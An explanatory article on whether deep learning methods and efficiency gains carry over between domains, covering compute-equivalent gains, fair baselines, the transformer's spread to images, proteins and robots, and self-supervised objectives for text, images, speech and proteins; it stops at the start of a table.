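# Cross-domain transfer of deep learning methods and algorithmic efficiency gains

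## What does it mean for a method or an efficiency gain to carry over between domains?

Cross-domain transfer of deep learning methods means taking techniques that researchers developed on one kind of data and using them on another. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Researchers developed most of its methods for a specific task, such as machine translation or labelling photographs. Other researchers then tried them on speech, protein sequences, molecules or robot control, with very mixed results.

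Here, a domain is a kind of data together with a task. Formal definitions are narrower. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) defines a domain as a space of possible inputs plus a probability distribution over them, so photographs from two different cameras could count as two domains. The looser definition is more useful for questions about methods, because few people doubt that a technique that works on photographs from one camera also works on photographs from another.

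### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The input arrives as a sequence of tokens, which are its smallest units: pieces of words, patches of an image, amino acids in a protein. The numbers by which the network multiplies them are its parameters, and a large model has billions. Training begins with random parameters. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong they are. The gradient then gives, for every parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimizer turns the gradient into an update. In its simplest form the rule is

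new parameter = old parameter − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. AdamW, long the default optimizer for language models, adds running averages of past gradients to this rule. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training starts, and tuning is the search for good values of such settings.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. For many common layers, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI trends, one pass of a token through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the gradient costs about four more. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the four from two matrix products of the same size as the original one: one gives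 the gradient for the parameters themselves, the other passes the error back to the layer before. Hence the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For example, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This estimate omits the computation that grows with the square of the input's length in a transformer, the now dominant kind of network, in which every token can draw information from every other. The omitted part is small for short texts but may not be for very long sequences.

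### What there is to reuse

A training run involves choices at several levels, and a researcher can borrow the choice at any one level from another domain without changing the others.

| Level | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How the layers connect and what each computes | The transformer |
| Training objective | What the loss rewards | Predicting a missing word from the words around it |
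| Optimizer and settings | How gradients become updates | AdamW with a given learning rate |
| Scaling recipe | How to divide compute between model size and data | About 20 tokens per parameter for language models |
| Data technique | Which examples the model sees, and in what form | Filtering web text for quality |
| Hardware-level implementation | How chips carry out the arithmetic | Dividing matrix products among several processors |

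Architectures usually have an inductive bias, a built-in assumption about the data. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filter at every position of an image, which makes sense if an edge or a texture means much the same wherever it appears. A faster way of multiplying matrices doesn't depend on such an assumption, but it helps only where matrix multiplication takes up much of the running time.

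The levels are not clearly separated. To compare training algorithms separately from models, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, had to ask whether batch normalization belongs to the algorithm or the model. (Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network using averages over the current batch of examples.) *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) includes the architecture, the optimizer, the normalization, the learning-rate schedule and the split between data and parameters in its definition of "algorithm". An "algorithmic gain" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

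### Method transfer and transfer learning

Method transfer means reusing a technique in a new domain and training a new model there, whereas transfer learning reuses a trained model. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) defines the deep learning version as starting the model for a new task from weights (parameters) learned on an earlier task. The model then usually trains further on the new data, a step called fine-tuning.

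*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) described two trends. Research communities were converging on similar approaches, using transformers for text, images, speech, tables, protein sequences and organic molecules. They were also beginning to share actual models, such as networks trained on text and images together. The first can happen without the second. For example, a laboratory that trains a transformer only on protein sequences borrows a method from language research, but not a model trained on language.

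The difference affects what counts as evidence. If a model trained on web text does well on chemistry questions after fine-tuning, it may be because the web text contained chemistry. That success does not show whether the same architecture and optimizer would work for a model that predicts the properties of molecules from their structure.

### Four outcomes

A method moved to a new domain may work unchanged, work after someone retunes its hyperparameters, work after someone redesigns the method itself, or fail to beat what people in that domain already use.

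The AlgoPerf benchmark provides examples of all four for optimizers. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 13 submissions on nine workloads, each a fixed pairing of model and data with a target score. The workloads cover image classification, speech recognition, translation, language modelling, MRI reconstruction, molecular property prediction and ad click prediction. Every submission had to use one configuration throughout, apart from the batch size. The winner was Schedule-Free AdamW, a variant of AdamW that needs no pre-planned schedule for lowering the learning rate. It reached the target on six of the nine workloads with its single configuration.

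Kasimbeg and colleagues measured how much retuning helps by trying 100 configurations for each of four optimizers. They scored speed as the time budget divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the workloads. Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each block of parameters as a matrix, scored 1.97 with its best configuration for each workload and 0.93 with its best single configuration. NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, fell less, from 1.51 to 0.99. Muon was therefore clearly better than NAdamW with retuning and slightly worse without it, so whether Muon "transfers" depends on whether it can be retuned for each workload.

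A small redesign can be enough for a method to carry over. Schedule-Free AdamW keeps two sets of weights, one for computing gradients and a running average that serves as the finished model. Batch normalization stores statistics during training for later use. The original version of Schedule-Free AdamW collected these statistics at the gradient weights but applied them to the averaged weights, and progress stalled on ResNet-50, an image classifier that depends on batch normalization. The new version collects the statistics in an extra pass at the averaged weights every third step. This made training stable, though the winning entry still missed the target on ResNet-50. Testing only on networks without batch normalization would not have revealed the problem, because they don't store these statistics.

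AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of the gradients to AdamW, comes closest to the fourth outcome. On language modelling it reached the target in 0.27 of the time budget, against 0.38 for the baseline, but it did poorly on other workloads and finished twelfth. Another AdEMAMix entry came second overall, but only because its settings phased in the slow average so gradually that it never really took effect, which made the entry well-tuned AdamW in practice. Even with a separate configuration for each workload, AdEMAMix scored 1.40, below NAdamW. Some of the failure may be due to incomplete tuning, since AdEMAMix had seven settings to search and NAdamW had three, but both got 100 trials. Nearly every finding that a method does not help is limited in this way by the effort put into making it work.

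### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Whether a method helps is a yes-or-no question. How much it helps is harder to state, because domains keep score in different units: word errors for speech, image quality for scans, accuracy for photographs. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common currency. Their procedure has four steps:

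1. Train a model without the new method, using compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model that has the same compute C and also the new method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to match that second result.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Suppose the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10²⁰. The gain is 3, and effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by this gain. A laboratory that uses 10²¹ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, meaning the old method would need that much to produce an equally good model.

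The size of an efficiency gain depends partly on the reference method, since a gain over a poor predecessor is easy to obtain. It also depends on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number, because some gains grow as training runs get larger. Gains also may not multiply when improvements are combined. When they combined a set of improvements whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7, the measured gain was 7.9.

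Whether a gain transfers depends most on how performance is measured. Davidson and colleagues warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, since extra compute tends to help broadly and many techniques do not. They estimated that training a language model to follow instructions using human feedback had a gain above 3,900 on tests of instruction following, above 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many more. These estimates are rough because they were inferred from published results rather than new experiments, but no plausible error would explain such large differences. All of those tests were in language, and there is no reason to expect gains on language and protein tasks to agree more closely.

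A compute-equivalent gain in training loss may not carry over to downstream performance, which is how well a model does at the tasks people want it for. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a standard step in the transformer's attention layers with a simpler function, the loss rose by only 2.4 per cent, but average accuracy on twelve language benchmarks fell by 16 percentage points.

### What makes a comparison fair

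The main evidence for a technique usually comes from the paper that introduces it, which means that the people proposing the technique also control the baselines, as Dahl and colleagues pointed out. The most common result is a poorly tuned baseline. Papers on new optimizers for language models have typically claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) took a recipe that many of those papers had used as their baseline and tuned only its learning rate. This made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters. Against a properly tuned AdamW, none of the ten other optimizers tested was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was only about 1.1 times as fast. Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because even similar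 optimizers can need very different settings.

The methods being compared also need equal compute. Almost any model improves with more training, so a new method that receives more of it will look better than it is. Matching the number of training steps is not enough, because one step of Muon involves more arithmetic than one step of AdamW. The timing of the measurement also matters. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a comparison halfway through may rank them incorrectly.

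Results vary by chance with the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting parameters and often the order of its training data. Zhao and colleagues compared 19 modified transformers with an unmodified one, on the same data and with almost exactly the same compute per step. They trained the unmodified model three times with different seeds, and its average accuracy was 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 per cent. That spread of nearly 0.4 points is about as large as the apparent improvement from several of the modifications. Only two improvements remained statistically significant after correction for the number of methods tested, and one of those two designs then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), a paper about a new architecture, also reports that the one seed behind an earlier comparison was unusually lucky for one version of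 the model and unusually unlucky for the other, which made the gap look as wide as it could.

These conditions conflict. Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every design, which kept the comparison controlled but tested only whether modifications work without retuning. Some that failed might have worked with different settings. Tuning each design separately and running it with several seeds would have settled more, but few studies do this because it takes many times as much compute. A claim about transfer needs two fair comparisons, one in the old domain and one in the new, each against a baseline that is strong in that domain.

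### Why the question matters

Some arguments about automated AI research treat efficiency gains as one general quantity. The simplest feedback model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses one number for algorithmic efficiency and another for AI capabilities. Better algorithms raise capabilities, and more capable systems find better algorithms. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains that effective compute plays a similar role in the debate over whether such a loop could be self-reinforcing. If the loop ran fast and the single numbers were a fair summary, every capability would rise together, including dangerous ones such as help with biological weapons. But a single number can represent efficiency only if gains found in one domain help in others. A later version of Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for gains that don't carry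 over, with AI systems getting rapidly better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work.

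## How did the transformer spread from translation to images, proteins and robots?

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a system for machine translation. Within six years, other researchers had used it to classify photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and control robot arms. The Vision Transformer needed few changes beyond the way images enter the network, while the protein version needed new kinds of layers.

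### How attention works

Most translation systems before 2017 were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time and keep a running summary. Each step depends on the one before, so a chip cannot process all positions at once. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence and left attention as the only way for information to pass between tokens.

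Inside the network, each token is a vector, meaning a list of numbers. An attention layer updates these vectors in five steps:

1. Multiply each token's vector by three learned matrices. This gives the token a query, a key and a value.
2. To update one token, take the dot product of its query with the key of every token. Each result is a score.
3. Divide the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key.
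4. Apply the softmax function: exponentiate each score and divide by the sum of the exponentials. The resulting weights are positive and add up to 1.
5. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add up the results.

If Q, K and V are matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

The division in step 3 matters because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. Without it, the softmax could put almost all the weight on one token, and the gradients would become too small to learn from.

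For example, take three tokens and d_k = 4. The first token's query is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the three keys are (1, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is

0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33).

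Listing the three tokens in a different order would give the same output, because positions do not appear in the formula. A convolutional network is designed for inputs in which neighbouring pixels are related, and a recurrent network is designed for inputs that have an order. Attention treats its input as an unordered set of vectors, so transformers usually add a position encoding to each token's vector to supply the order. Vaswani and colleagues used sine and cosine waves for this, and found that encodings learned during training worked equally well. Any data that can be turned into a list of vectors can go into the same network, but the network has to learn the layout of the data from examples.

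The drawback is that n tokens need n² attention scores, so doubling the length of the input quadruples the number of scores. This was not a problem for translation. An attention layer needs on the order of n² × d operations, where d is the length of a token's vector, and a recurrent layer needs on the order of n × d². Most sentences have fewer tokens than d, so attention usually needs fewer operations than recurrence.

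On a standard English-to-German test, the larger of two transformers scored 28.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after training with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The best earlier result was 26.36, from a combination of several models trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The smaller transformer, trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, also beat every earlier system on German, but it scored 38.1 on French, where several older systems scored above 40. Vaswani and colleagues took the older systems' scores from earlier publications, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gap.

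### Images as sequences of patches

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. If each pixel were a token, one attention operation would need about 2.5 billion scores. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) instead split the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 tokens and about 38,000 scores. A single learned matrix turns each patch's pixel values into a token vector.

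They changed very little after that step. Their Vision Transformer has the usual transformer layers, and they copied two of its three sizes from the language model BERT. They numbered the patches in a single sequence, like words in a sentence. Position encodings that reflected the two-dimensional grid did not significantly improve results, because the model learned from the data which patches were in the same row or column. Earlier researchers had designed special attention patterns for images, but these were hard to run efficiently on AI chips. A standard transformer could use the fast implementations that language researchers had already written.

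The Vision Transformer's accuracy depended on the amount of training data. Vision Transformers trained only on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled photographs, scored a few percentage points below ResNets (a family of convolutional networks) of similar size. They scored higher than ResNets when both were trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal set of about 300 million labelled images. The largest Vision Transformer reached 88.55 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after 2,500 core-days of training on Google's TPU chips, compared with 87.54 per cent for a large ResNet trained on the same images for 9,900 core-days.

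Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of JFT-300M, using the same settings for each. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more. They argued that the built-in assumptions of convolution help when data are scarce, while a model with enough data can learn the relevant patterns itself. In a further comparison on the full dataset, Vision Transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy.

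### Convolutional networks with better tuning

That two- to fourfold gain is relative to ResNets, a design from 2015. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the difference was due to attention. They started with a ResNet-50 that scored 76.1 per cent on ImageNet and first changed only its training, using methods common for vision transformers: the AdamW optimiser, 300 passes over the data instead of 90, and stronger random alterations of the training images. Accuracy rose to 78.8 per cent.

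Then they copied design choices one at a time from Swin, a transformer that computes attention only within small windows of the image. They made the filters larger, removed most of the activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers) and replaced batch normalization with the layer normalization that transformers use. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, contains no attention and reached 82.0 per cent, against 81.3 for a Swin model that needs about the same amount of computation per image. Nearly half of the 5.9-point improvement came from the training recipe. Liu and colleagues also built versions with the layout of the original Vision Transformer. At three sizes, these scored 79.7, 82.0 and 82.6 per cent, against 79.8, 81.8 and 82.6 for the transformers.

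Those comparisons used ImageNet alone, where nobody had expected transformers to do best. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images. They kept the published architecture and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate. The largest network reached 90.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4 chips. They estimated that a Vision Transformer with 90.2 per cent accuracy would have needed 120,000 core-hours on the same chips, and one with 90.3 per cent would have needed 130,000.

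This comparison is approximate because it counts chip time instead of FLOP, the transformers had trained on a slightly different set of 3 billion images, and the NFNets were designed to run fast on that chip. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a general two- to fourfold advantage for attention. The Vision Transformer had a compute-equivalent gain over the ResNets of 2020, but the gain seems to disappear against a stronger convolutional network.

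Vision Transformers nevertheless became a standard component. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, lists two of them, SigLIP and DINOv2, as the usual image encoders in current robot models. Accuracy at equal compute cannot explain their adoption. Smith and colleagues suggest the reason is practical, because transformers can use similar components for several kinds of data.

### Proteins

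A protein is a chain of amino acids, so it resembles a sentence, but the task is to predict its three-dimensional shape. Data were also much scarcer, because experiments had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins. AlphaFold 2, described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), therefore relies on much more built-in knowledge than the Vision Transformer.

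AlphaFold 2's input includes an alignment, a table in which each row is the sequence of a related protein and each column is a position in the chain. Positions that touch in the folded protein often mutate together, so the alignment contains clues about the shape. The Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks, processes two arrays. The first has a vector for every entry of the alignment. The second, called the pair representation, has a vector for every pair of amino acids that describes how they are related.

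Each Evoformer block changes ordinary attention in several ways:

- In the alignment, attention runs along rows and columns separately. The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* (2024) explains that this replaces standard attention because the arrays are two-dimensional.
- The pair representation adds a term to the attention scores within each row. What the network has already worked out about two positions therefore affects how much information passes between them.
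- Products of the vectors in two columns, summed over all the related proteins, update the entry for that pair of positions.
- Triangle updates revise the entry for amino acids i and j using the entries for i and k and for j and k. The reason is geometric: the distances among three points have to satisfy the triangle inequality, so the three entries constrain one another.

There are two kinds of triangle update, one that uses attention and one that needs less computation because it only multiplies entries together. Jumper and colleagues found that networks with either kind alone could produce highly accurate structures and that using both was better, so attention was useful for this step but not essential. A separate module then places the amino acids in space, using a form of attention whose result stays the same if the whole protein is rotated or shifted.

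In CASP14, a blind test on newly determined protein structures, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. CASP14 compared whole systems, so the result doesn't show what attention contributed. AlphaFold 2 also trained on its own confident predictions for about 350,000 further sequences, and its designers credit its built-in physical and geometric assumptions for how efficiently it learned from limited data. That fits the Vision Transformer experiments, in which built-in assumptions helped most on small datasets.

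The pair representation takes a lot of computation. An array for r amino acids has r² entries, and if each entry attends to the r entries in its row, the number of attention scores grows with r³. On the same type of chip, a prediction took 0.6 minutes for 256 amino acids and 2.1 hours for 2,500, so a chain about ten times as long took about 200 times longer.

By 2024, several other systems, including OpenFold and RosettaFold, also combined an alignment with a pair representation, and AlphaFold 3 had extended structure prediction to DNA, RNA and small molecules.

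### Games and robots

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that bring reward. The usual methods estimate the future reward of each action and improve these estimates step by step. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) instead treated the problem as sequence prediction. They represented each episode as a repeating series of three tokens: the total reward still to come, the current state and the action taken. They then trained a GPT-style transformer to predict the actions. Given a high target reward, the model produces the actions that would normally accompany it.

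Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 points on nine datasets of simulated walking and running, compared with 63.9 for CQL, a leading conventional method. Across four Atari games, it scored higher than CQL on Breakout and Seaquest, slightly lower on Pong and far lower on Qbert (15.4 compared with 104.2).

Chen and colleagues also trained a model to imitate only the best 10 per cent of the recorded data. On a partly different set of control tasks, it averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from copying the best examples when good ones are plentiful. With little data, this approach failed, scoring 2.5 on Pong against Decision Transformer's 106.1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names "trajectory stitching" as Decision Transformer's central limitation, meaning that it has difficulty combining good parts of different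 episodes into a better one.

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, went further and trained a single transformer, Gato, on 604 tasks that included playing games, captioning images, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato splits text into word pieces and images into patches, as the Vision Transformer does with images, and converts continuous quantities, such as the forces at a robot's joints, into whole numbers from a range of 1,024. It has 1.2 billion parameters, few enough to control a robot in real time, and it reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 tasks. Most of its training data came from specialist agents for individual tasks, and those specialists still performed better on Atari. Gato shows that one network can handle very different kinds of data, but it doesn't show that one network handles them better than separate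 networks would.

Decision Transformer and Gato are cases of method transfer, while *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) added transfer learning. It took vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and trained them further to control a robot. It represented each movement as eight whole numbers, for changes in position and rotation, the gripper and whether the task was finished. The model produced these numbers in the same way as words and needed no new parameters. Continuing to train on web data alongside the robot data led to better generalisation than training on robot data alone.

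In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 handled unfamiliar objects significantly better than earlier systems and could follow instructions absent from the robot data, such as placing an object on a particular number. One of those earlier systems, RT-1, was a transformer with 35 million parameters trained on the same robot data. Since both are transformers, the improvement over RT-1 has to come from pretraining, size or other differences. RT-2's physical skills remained limited to those in the robot data, and its largest version, with 55 billion parameters, could choose only one to three actions per second.

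### Robot models in 2025 and 2026

Models of this type are called vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works on them and related systems. Most of the recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters. According to *Physical AI*, a typical design has a Vision Transformer for the camera images, a pretrained language transformer and a smaller "action expert". One example is π0.5, from April 2025. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry to a contest in simulated homes, reports that developers still widely use π0.5 as a starting point. For 14 of its tasks, the entry used an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, because the agent could solve some tasks that the specialised model couldn't.

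Language models' internal layers carried over well to robots, but their way of producing output did not, so the main change since RT-2 has been in how models produce actions. Dividing movements into 256 steps works poorly for fast, delicate motion, and producing one number at a time is slow. Current models usually generate a group of future movements as continuous values, often with diffusion or a related method. Kadam and Parsa give the example of OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A new fine-tuning recipe replaced its action tokens with continuous values and produced them in parallel. Its average on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, rose from 76.5 to 97.1 per cent, and it ran 26 times faster.

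Larger language models don't reliably make better robots. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compares three pretrained models on real robots and reports that greater size did not consistently help, and that only PaliGemma 2 ever succeeded at folding a shirt. Other researchers are still trying much larger models. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a system with a frozen model of 552 billion parameters, ten times the size of RT-2, and trains only the parts that connect the model to the robot and produce the actions.

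High benchmark scores also overstate how well these models work. OpenVLA and π0 both scored above 90 per cent on LIBERO but fell to 0 when testers moved the objects slightly. New architectures usually arrive with new data and training settings, so it is hard to know which design choices matter. SimVLA, a deliberately simple model with half a billion parameters and a standardised training recipe, scored 98.6 per cent on LIBERO, as high as far larger models.

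### How much was due to the architecture?

The case for the architecture itself is strongest in translation, where transformers gave better results with less training compute. Even there, part of the advantage came from how well the transformer suited the available hardware. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot-product attention over another form with similar theoretical complexity because very fast code for multiplying matrices already existed for those chips.

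Data and training recipes explain most of the improvement in image models that people first credited to attention. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed model. In proteins, attention was one of many components in a system, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

In robotics, the transformer's main attraction is probably its pretrained weights. Brohan and colleagues point out that their vision-language models had already been through expensive training, and that robot data on a similar scale were unlikely to exist soon. A fair test of the architecture would compare it with a different kind of network given the same web-scale pretraining, and none of the robot comparisons above does this.

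Shared tools and weights can also spread designs that are no longer pure transformers. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) describes a robot model built on the language model Qwen3.5-2B. Only six of the language model's 24 layers use full attention. The other 18 use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size running summary and so avoids the quadratic growth in computation. The robot's action expert copies weights from both kinds of layer, so it uses a mix that researchers chose for language modeling.

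## Does learning from unlabelled data work the same way for text, images, speech and proteins?

The pretrained language models inside robot systems learned mostly from unlabelled text, through self-supervised pretraining. In this method, a model predicts parts of the data from other parts, so the predicted parts serve as the labels. Researchers have used it for text, images, speech and proteins, but in each domain they had to decide how much of the input to hide, what the model should predict and how to score the prediction. Methods for text worked on proteins with almost no changes, but needed many changes to work on images and speech.

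### Three families of objective

Next-token prediction trains a model to predict each token from the tokens before it. For a sequence x₁, …, x_T, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. GPT models use this loss. Every token provides a training signal, but the model can use only the context on one side.

Masked prediction hides a set M of tokens and lets the model use the context on both sides. If x̃ is the input with those tokens hidden, the loss is

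L = −Σ_{i∈M} log p(xᵢ | x̃).

BERT, Google's 2018 language model, predicts 15 per cent of the tokens during training, so most of the text provides no direct training signal. For continuous data such as pixel values, squared error often replaces log probability as the training objective.

The third family compares representations, which are the vectors a network computes from its input. In contrastive learning, the network has to pick out the matching vector from a set of distractors. If c is the network's output, q the correct target and Q the set of all candidates, the loss is

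L = −log [ exp(sim(c, q)/κ) / Σ_{q̃∈Q} exp(sim(c, q̃)/κ) ].

Here sim is the cosine similarity and κ is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose κ is 0.1, the similarity to the target is 0.5, and the similarity to each of 100 distractors is 0. The numerator is e⁵ ≈ 148 and the denominator is 248, so the target gets a probability of 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. If the similarity to the target were also 0, the loss would be 4.6.

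Self-distillation needs no distractors. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network, whose weights are a running average of the student's. In DINO, an image method, the two networks receive differently altered versions of the same picture. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) instead hide part of the student's input and train it to predict the teacher's vectors for the hidden part. *Human-JEPA* (2026) gives the main term of the loss for video as

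L = ‖g(f(x̃)) − f̄(x)‖₁ at the hidden positions,

where f is the student, f̄ the teacher and g a small predictor network.

Matching representations can lead to collapse, in which both networks give the same vector for every input, so they match perfectly but have learned nothing. Contrastive losses prevent this with distractors, while the other methods usually rely on the slowly changing teacher and on rescaling its outputs. *LeJEPA* (2025) uses no teacher and adds a loss term that pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction.

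### How much to hide

Filling in a few missing words takes some knowledge of grammar and meaning. A missing image patch is often much easier to fill in, because colours and edges continue from the patches around it. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore hid 75 per cent of the patches and trained a Vision Transformer to reconstruct their pixels. The main network receives only 49 of the 196 patches.

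Linear probing tests the representations by freezing the network and training a single layer on top to classify images. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose with the masking ratio, from 54.6 per cent at the lowest ratio to 73.5 per cent around the best one. Accuracy after fine-tuning the whole network depended less on the ratio, and any ratio between 40 and 80 per cent worked well.

Two other parts of BERT's design had to change. BERT usually replaces each hidden token with a placeholder. With 75 per cent of an image hidden, most of the input would be placeholders, which real images never contain. He and colleagues kept placeholders out of the main network and added them only in a small second network, the decoder, which reconstructs the pixels. This raised linear-probing accuracy from 59.6 to 73.5 per cent and cut training compute by a factor of 3.3. The decoder needed several layers, whereas BERT's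 can be very simple, because pixels carry less meaning than words. With only one decoder layer, the last layers of the main network specialised in pixel detail, and linear-probing accuracy was 65.5 per cent. After fine-tuning, models trained with one decoder layer were almost as accurate as those trained with more.

BERT's 15 per cent masking rate turned out to be a convention rather than a property of language. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that the best rate was 15 per cent for a model with 51 million parameters, 20 per cent for 124 million and 40 per cent for 354 million, though with much longer training the largest model did about equally well at 15 and 40 per cent. A higher rate gives the model more predictions to learn from but less context for each. When they varied the number of predictions and the amount of hidden text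 separately, more predictions improved results and hiding more text made them worse. The best masking rate therefore depends on the model as well as on how redundant the data are.

### Speech has no ready-made tokens

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) lists three obstacles to applying existing methods to speech. One recording contains many sounds, so a model can't treat it as a single object, the way many image methods treat a picture. There is no dictionary of sound units for the model to predict. The units also vary in length, and the boundaries between them aren't marked.

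In *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), the model learns its own units during training:

1. A convolutional network turns the sound into about 50 vectors per second.
2. Training hides about 49 per cent of these vectors, in runs of at least ten. Single gaps would be too easy, because neighbouring vectors are very similar.
3. To make a target, the model picks one entry from each of two learned lists of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations.
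4. For each hidden position, a transformer has to identify the right target among 100 distractors from the same recording, using the contrastive loss above.

After pretraining on 53,200 hours of unlabelled audio, the model needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech, plus a separate language model, to reach a word error rate of 4.8 per cent on clean recordings and 8.2 per cent on harder ones.

HuBERT replaces the contrastive task with ordinary masked prediction. It first sorts short slices of sound into 100 clusters and uses the cluster numbers as if they were words. After a round of training, it sorts the network's vectors into 500 clusters and trains again. The clusters don't have to correspond to real speech sounds. Hsu and colleagues argue that consistent targets matter more than correct ones. HuBERT matched or beat wav2vec 2.0. It also avoids having to choose distractors, which *Self-Supervised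 Speech Representation Learning* (2022) calls difficult for speech because a smooth signal doesn't divide naturally into matching and non-matching pieces.

### Proteins need few changes

A protein is already a sequence of separate units from a small alphabet, so researchers could use BERT's objective almost unchanged. The best-known examples are the ESM models. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) credits ESM-1b, trained on 250 million sequences, with showing that information about structure and function emerges from masked prediction. Its successor, ESM-2, made it possible to predict a protein's atomic-level structure directly from a language model.

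ESM-2 is trained to predict randomly selected amino acids from the rest of the sequence. *A Protein Structure Prediction Approach Leveraging Transformer and CNN Integration* (2024) notes that the attention patterns of models trained this way correspond to maps of which amino acids touch in the folded protein. This makes sense because amino acids that touch often mutate together, a pattern also found in AlphaFold 2's alignments.

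Language-model designs other than BERT's also carried over to proteins. *ProtTrans* (2020) trained several of them on raw protein sequences. The models' vectors partly grouped proteins by structural class, enzyme activity and location in the cell, although training used no labels for these properties. ProGen and ProtGPT2 generate new proteins, some of which are functional. None of these models connects a sequence to a written description of what the protein does; making that connection still takes labelled examples.

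### One objective in three domains

The most direct test of a shared objective is *data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), which trained separate transformers on images, speech and text. In each domain, a teacher network receives the complete input and a student network receives a masked version. The student predicts the average of the teacher's top K layers at the masked positions. Because the teacher uses self-attention, each target depends on the whole image, recording or text.

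| | Images | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
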